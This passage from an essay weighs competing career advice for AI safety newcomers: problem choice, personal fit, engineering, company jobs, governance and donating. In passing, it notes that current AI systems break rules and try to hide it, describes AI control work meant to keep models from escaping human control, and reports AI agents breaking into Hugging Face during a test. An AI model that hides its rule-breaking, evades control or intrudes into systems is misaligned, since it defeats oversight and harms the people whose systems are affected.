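In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) goes much further than Shah. He spent about a decade on these problems and thinks nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution. He also thinks stopping the development of AGI is more important. He would probably reject Shah's assumption that topics rarely differ in value by a factor of 50, since he thinks most alignment research does little to show how to align an AGI.

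Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions, to work out which ones, and to start doubting the answers they have accepted. He worries most about background assumptions, because people can go years without questioning them and build a career on them in the meantime. He still wants newcomers to learn from earlier researchers. He says people who ask "Alignment to what?" are often just picking the easiest assumption to question, to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them.

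His main exercise is a game called Builder/Breaker. The player proposes a complete plan for a safe and useful AGI, then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He recommends complete plans for beginners because someone who looks at one component at a time may not notice that the difficult part has moved to another. He suggests breaking five plans, doing other work for a while, then proposing and breaking one or two more. After each failure, the player proposes a general rule about what any successful plan must do, then tries to refute it.

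He warns that the important problems are hard to explain, so they attract less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. He would rather people openly decided not to accept these disadvantages than took a job on a related problem and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard part.

Wentworth is more encouraging in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He argues that alignment has no paradigm, or shared way of framing its problems, so it needs people who aren't committed to senior researchers' strategies. He tells newcomers to ask what the field's most important problems are and how they will solve them. In his experience, the most common mistake newcomers make is having no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would help overcome them.

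People who try to be original often end up with the same obvious idea as everyone else, so Wentworth advises them to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He expects independent researchers to read widely, partly to avoid repeating strategies that have failed, and to spend a lot of time explaining their approach to people who see the problem differently. He says his guide is mainly for people who want to work things out for themselves, which is less necessary for those who work under a mentor or at an organization.

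*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* supports him by comparing AI safety to chemistry. A chemist can be productive without a first-principles understanding of why chemistry matters, because the field has an established way to find useful questions, and AI safety does not. But the essay accepts that many researchers develop their best intuitions by doing research, as Nanda did.

### Are the problems with fast feedback the important ones?

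Nanda and Ngo both steer beginners toward work where they can quickly tell whether it is succeeding. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people who stick to neat empirical or mathematical questions are searching where it is easy to look instead of where the solution is likely to be. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* similarly says that interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback. The commenter thinks that most directions that could help to align AGI offer neither and are "utterly soul grinding" to work on. The commenter's argument may well explain why people choose interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability won't help.

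The best argument for Benson-Tilsen's position is that results from current models may not apply to later ones. One of his readers says that Anthropic's researchers can demonstrate problems and measure today's models, but none has a theory that would justify extreme confidence that a technique will work on future models. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likens most current alignment research to sketching the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability to learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. He thinks even the abstract mathematical work he considers healthy would take a very long time to produce useful results.

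But researchers without feedback may not find out that they are wrong. Players of Builder/Breaker get quick answers, but they judge for themselves whether a plan has failed and may miss a flaw. Outside criticism can be slow, as it was for natural abstractions. The critic who found the problem with infinite variables questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He still couldn't follow all of the mathematics, and he published an unfinished review roughly a year later.

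The case for experiments has become stronger since 2021, when Wentworth wrote that alignment was largely a problem that hadn't happened yet, involving technology that nobody had invented. Researchers can now study AI systems that break rules and try to hide it. If AI systems that can do research arrive in 2027, as some forecasters expect, today's models also closely resemble the first systems that could take over alignment research. Experiments on today's models are then likely to help with the "moon" goal of aligning those first systems, though they may reveal little about much more capable successors.

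Short timelines are an even bigger problem for Benson-Tilsen's research advice. He imagines that a method nobody has thought of yet might solve alignment within 50 years. That fits his view that stopping AGI comes first, but people who expect AGI within a few years, with no pause, have little reason to follow his research advice, even if they agree with him about how hard alignment is.

For many jobs at AI companies, the choice of problem may now matter less than it did when Shah was defending inside views. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Shah's team at Google DeepMind now struggles more to get obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organization than to work out the ideal approach. Shah still values new ideas from outside the company. He singled out the nonprofit Redwood Research for its work on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even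 if it is trying to, and for its distinction between models a company can trust and models it can't.

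## How they weigh research, engineering, policy and donating

Getting safety measures adopted takes engineers, managers and policy specialists as well as researchers, so newcomers have to decide what kind of work to do. Ngo tells them to decide mainly by personal fit, which he defines as a combination of what people are really good at and really enjoy. He thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps" the other differences in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs.

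### How much personal fit can decide

A simple model makes the claim easier to test:

good done = value of the path × performance in it

Suppose policy work is twice as valuable as research when done equally well, but a particular person would perform five times as well in research. Research then scores 1 × 5 = 5 and policy scores 2 × 1 = 2. The field that suits the person better scores higher whenever the gap in performance is larger than the gap in value. Ngo gives no figures for either gap, but elsewhere in his guide he says that one plan for governing AI could be 10 or 100 times as effective as another. If policy careers were that much more valuable than research careers, the same person would score at least 10 in policy and still 5 in research.

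The two claims are easier to reconcile when someone is unsure which path is better. Suppose one path is worth 10 and the other 1, and the person is 60 percent sure that policy is the better one. On average, policy is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and research is worth 4.6, so policy is only 1.4 times as valuable. If the person would perform five times better in research, research would still be the better choice until they were about 91 percent sure of policy. Ngo was also comparing plans, and someone with a talent for governance is more likely to find the best one.

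In the model, personal fit matters less when people are nearly certain about which work is most valuable. Benson-Tilsen, who puts stopping AGI ahead of alignment research, thinks even raising human intelligence would be a better investment than alignment research. Under the model, anyone who shares his confidence would put a very low value on most alignment jobs, and being excellent at one would barely raise its value.

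The model also leaves out the other applicants. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* points out that in a highly competitive role, the best candidate has to be enough better than the next to justify the effort of changing careers. If the best candidate would score 5 and the next best 4.5, hiring the best adds only 0.5. Someone who scores 2 in a job that would otherwise stay empty adds more. Ngo's friend who talked four organizations into creating jobs for her probably had no competition for them.

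This is an argument for looking beyond research, but people's experiences of doing so vary a lot. One technical researcher left in 2024 to co-direct the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, after almost turning the job down. They planned to return to research after a year, but they enjoyed running an organization more, and a year later they were managing hiring, programs and events at a larger one. They think the move was at least ten times as good as staying in research, and say research fellowships get thousands of applications while far fewer people apply to manage researchers.

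In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026) describes a much harder start. Career advisers told Marais, a freelance web designer, that the field needed her skills. She spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organizations without pay, supporting herself with paid work elsewhere. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract. One reader replied that people should say AI safety is short of highly skilled generalists, rather than just generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how he could put that in a job advertisement without just selecting for self-confidence.

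The director already had a research background, which employers value in managers but few applicants for management jobs have. Marais had skills that are common outside the field, and she also had to show employers that she understood AI safety. Two cases can't show how common either situation is, but they suggest asking who else could do a job before giving up paid work for it.

### What is left of the case for engineers

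In 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic argued in *AI safety needs great engineers* that safety research had become experimental and that few people in the field could build the experiments. He thought that language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, might already have some of the problems of later, more dangerous models, so researchers could start testing solutions. But the experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code. Jones said that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other organizations felt the same.

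Jones told readers that if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one, the leading safety labs wanted to interview them immediately. Rogers-Smith repeated this test but cautioned that it identified people who could contribute in their first week, and that those who failed it might still become such engineers.

Only very good engineers were ever in short supply. One of Jones's readers, a self-taught programmer, had spent four frustrating years trying to enter the field, and felt the message had been "this is an emergency," but that only exceptional programmers who could live in the Bay Area could help. Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for 30 places on a training course.

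AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and an AI agent can often add the feature or fix the bug in Jones's test, so passing it shows much less about the person who submits the code. His argument that research and engineering were merging has held up better, because AI tools have blurred the line further. As examples, he said that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communications protocol.

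Some of the remaining work involves balancing a model's many requirements, which is hard for reasons that have little to do with writing code. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind has to produce one version of Gemini, its main AI model, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly damage something else. The people his team hires to get such changes adopted still need some research skill, because someone has to build a good test of whether the change works and avoid tuning the change to that test.

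Shah said this in December 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since. Experienced engineers who know how to change a large system without breaking it still have good reason to apply. Spending years learning to program in order to help with AI safety is harder to recommend to a beginner. Beginners may also have trouble finding openings. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team had received so many AI-assisted applications that it was less likely to advertise jobs openly.

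### Is a job at a leading AI company a safe bet?

Rogers-Smith worried that people would spend a couple of years building skills and then never move to the most valuable alignment work, which he said could happen even at companies that claim to focus on safety. But he thought Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood all seemed like "a safe bet." One reader accepted Redwood but was very surprised by the other three. The reader asked whether Rogers-Smith meant only their safety teams, and thought it "very bad" to tell newcomers to trust the three companies leading the development of more capable AI. He may have meant only safety teams, since his next sentence discusses building skills outside safety teams at other companies, but he didn't make that clear.

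Shah's argument for working on a company safety team is that such teams probably have the most influence on the technical steps people take to make AI systems safe. He leads one of these teams, which gives him an interest in saying this but also lets him see from the inside which ideas companies use.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) argues that an employee who does safety work that an AI company wants for commercial reasons adds roughly nothing, because the company would have paid someone else to do it. Unsafe products drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, so companies will fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than a dollar spent on making AI more capable. Safety jobs at companies can still be useful, according to the essay. People who care about catastrophic risks may do the work better and stop a company from hiding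 a problem instead of fixing it, and some work on those risks has little commercial value.

The economic argument holds only if money is what limits safety work. Shah describes a company that knows of many ways to make its models safer but can only carry out a few at a time. An employee who gets one more adopted has added something a bigger budget might not have bought, unless the next applicant would have managed it too. This makes a company job a better bet for people who are unusually good at getting things done in a large organization, a skill Ngo also thinks is rare in the field.

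Shah and the essay's author disagree about AI control. Shah expects that, in the medium term, DeepMind will rely mainly on control to argue that Gemini won't cause harm by escaping human control. He called an opening for security engineers to work on it "hugely impactful." The essay's author would prefer companies not to introduce control measures yet, so that AI systems have failures large and visible enough to alarm governments while they are still too weak to take over. But companies would then have to recognize when AI became too dangerous and introduce the measures in time. The author isn't sure how long that would take, and Shah's account of how slowly changes get through suggests that waiting would be very risky.

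People who want to stay outside AI companies may give up less than they think. Access to the most advanced models varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study these models.

### Ngo's advice on governance

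Ngo mainly advises people entering governance research to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. His list of topics without an expert includes records of computer-chip use that nobody can secretly alter, ways to detect hidden data centers, gaps in American export controls, and how public debate about AI might become polarized. He thinks someone with no background could advance knowledge of one of these topics within six months, and he advises people to write about their topic as well as read about it. They can move on to broad strategy questions once they have some detailed expertise to draw on.

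Ngo's estimate that people could become experts in six months is probably too optimistic for some of the topics. One reader asked whether people could become experts in preventing the theft of AI models without first becoming experts in information security. The estimate is easier to believe for people who already have the relevant expertise and only have to learn how it applies to AGI.

He also thinks people overrate analysis and underrate proposals. He finds quantitative models of big questions, such as when AGI will arrive, particularly unhelpful. A very successful model might raise his confidence in a claim from 25 to 75 percent, which would triple the expected value of a plan that works only if the claim is true. But a better plan could be 10 or 100 times as effective.

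This comparison somewhat understates how useful models can be. A model that lowered the probability from 25 percent to 1 percent would cut the plan's estimated value by a factor of 25, and could save people from spending years on it. A model might also show which of two plans is worth 100 times as much as the other. Ngo's complaint that modelers can adjust a few uncertain numbers until the answer matches their intuitions is a stronger reason to be wary of models. Even so, anyone considering a five-year PhD would be foolish to ignore forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

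Ngo advises people who want to change how AI companies behave to make concrete requests. In his experience, telling companies to care more about safety rarely works. They respond much better to a request that lists the necessary steps and names someone who has agreed to lead the work, provided that it doesn't conflict much with their main research. Shah, speaking from the company's side, similarly told 80,000 Hours that outsiders should ask someone at a company whether a project would be useful before they put much time into it. They should then offer a solution or a way to measure a problem, and find out how much computing the solution needs and how much it would slow the product down. He prefers the simplest method that works, because a solution that several teams have to build together is much harder to introduce.

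### Do people need better proposals or more public support?

When Ngo published his guide in 2023, Peter Park suggested adding raising public awareness of AGI's dangers as a category of work. Park thought this might be some of the most valuable work because governance ideas can't succeed without public support. Ngo disagreed. He thought the main shortage was of good concrete proposals, and that public support would grow anyway as companies released more powerful AI.

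Another reader, Akash, called this a major disagreement in AI governance. He wanted more of both kinds of work but was more excited about building political support. He thought too few people were doing it, and some governance professionals he trusted also considered it the higher priority. He was also more sympathetic to strict regulation, which needs more support to pass. Ngo answered that people underestimated how concrete a proposal has to be. If it requires companies to pass safety tests, for example, someone has to describe the tests. He added that advances in AI had just produced a huge amount of political will "for free," and that the best the field could do with it was call for a six-month pause, a proposal he considered deeply flawed.

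Ngo was partly right that concern would grow by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *Assessing the impact of safety work* credits this incident with making companies much more willing to invest in safety. But a friend of its author does policy advocacy in Germany and finds that politicians are often shocked when he explains the incident in detail. They had not fully understood it from the news, so advocates still had work to do.

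Political opposition has become better organized too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First, a group that supports congressional candidates who want safety rules. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million this year. These figures don't cover all of either side's money, but they show that better AI doesn't automatically bring political support. Shah would also like independent auditors to have enough access to companies to check their safety practices, but he isn't sure this is possible in the current political climate.

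Akash's side of the argument therefore looks stronger than it did in 2023, although Ngo's point about being ready still holds. *Assessing the impact of safety work* combines both views. Its author expects that if a much worse incident happens, governments will listen to groups that warned them beforehand and already have a plan. It recommends funding advocacy, as well as research on how countries could verify that others are keeping to an AI treaty. Several of Ngo's neglected topics, such as detecting data centers and inspecting models on site, would help with verification.

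Shah himself would choose governance over research if he had to change careers now. Wiblin reports that one of Shah's top two choices would be finding ways to speed up governance. Shah expects AI to accelerate alignment research about as much as it accelerates other AI research, but governance needs different skills, and he doubts that the people who do it will want to use AI to go faster. His other choice is AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of companies' safety practices that Zach Stein-Perlman runs alone, perhaps half-time. Shah can already do technical research as well as almost anyone, so his choices reflect where he thinks people are scarce more than his own fit.

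### Donating

Ngo's list of ways to help includes research, engineering, operations, field building, politics and communications, but not donating. Shah's FAQ covers only technical research, so it doesn't compare research with earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income). Rogers-Smith discusses money mainly from the recipient's side, and thinks that people who want to enter the field don't apply for enough grants.

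*Assessing the impact of safety work* advises people with high salaries to consider donating. Its author considers earning to give a fine reason to work at an AI company, thinks policy advocacy is much shorter of funding than technical research, and suggests donating to ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Advice to pivot into AI safety* also mentions donating as an alternative for people who aren't sure that changing careers would do any good.

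Some alignment researchers have promised to donate very large sums. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. That 80 percent was worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public in November. One of the seven is Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, according to KQED's version of the article. He is both doing direct work and earning to give, though very few people will ever have that option.

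| Source of money | Amount | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | A promise, covering whatever causes they choose |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of the company, or about $75 billion at the November valuation | Needed stockholders' approval; can't use the shares for lobbying or political giving |
| Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker | More than $8 billion since 2014 | Also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes |

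Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what its fund might address. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the shares could lose value. One person interviewed for Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* contrasted this money with donations from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 because of fraud. Charities had to worry about returning FTX's grants, but they wouldn't have to return money from legitimately earned shares even if AI companies crashed.

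Someone who donates $50,000 a year would need more than two million years to give as much as the founders have promised. So starting a career to fund ordinary technical safety research looks like a poor plan in late 2026, especially for people who could do useful work themselves. Donating from an existing salary is easier to defend, particularly when the money goes to political groups, which Anthropic's fund can't support with its shares, or to organizations that criticize Anthropic and may not want its founders' money. Such a donation can also arrive before next spring, which matters if AI that can replace researchers is coming in 2027.

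If the large donations arrive, charities and donors will need more people who can find good projects and check them. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Some AI safety grantmakers say they already miss good opportunities because they are understaffed. Someone with good judgment about research but no strong wish to do it may now do more good by choosing where other people's money goes than by earning money to give.
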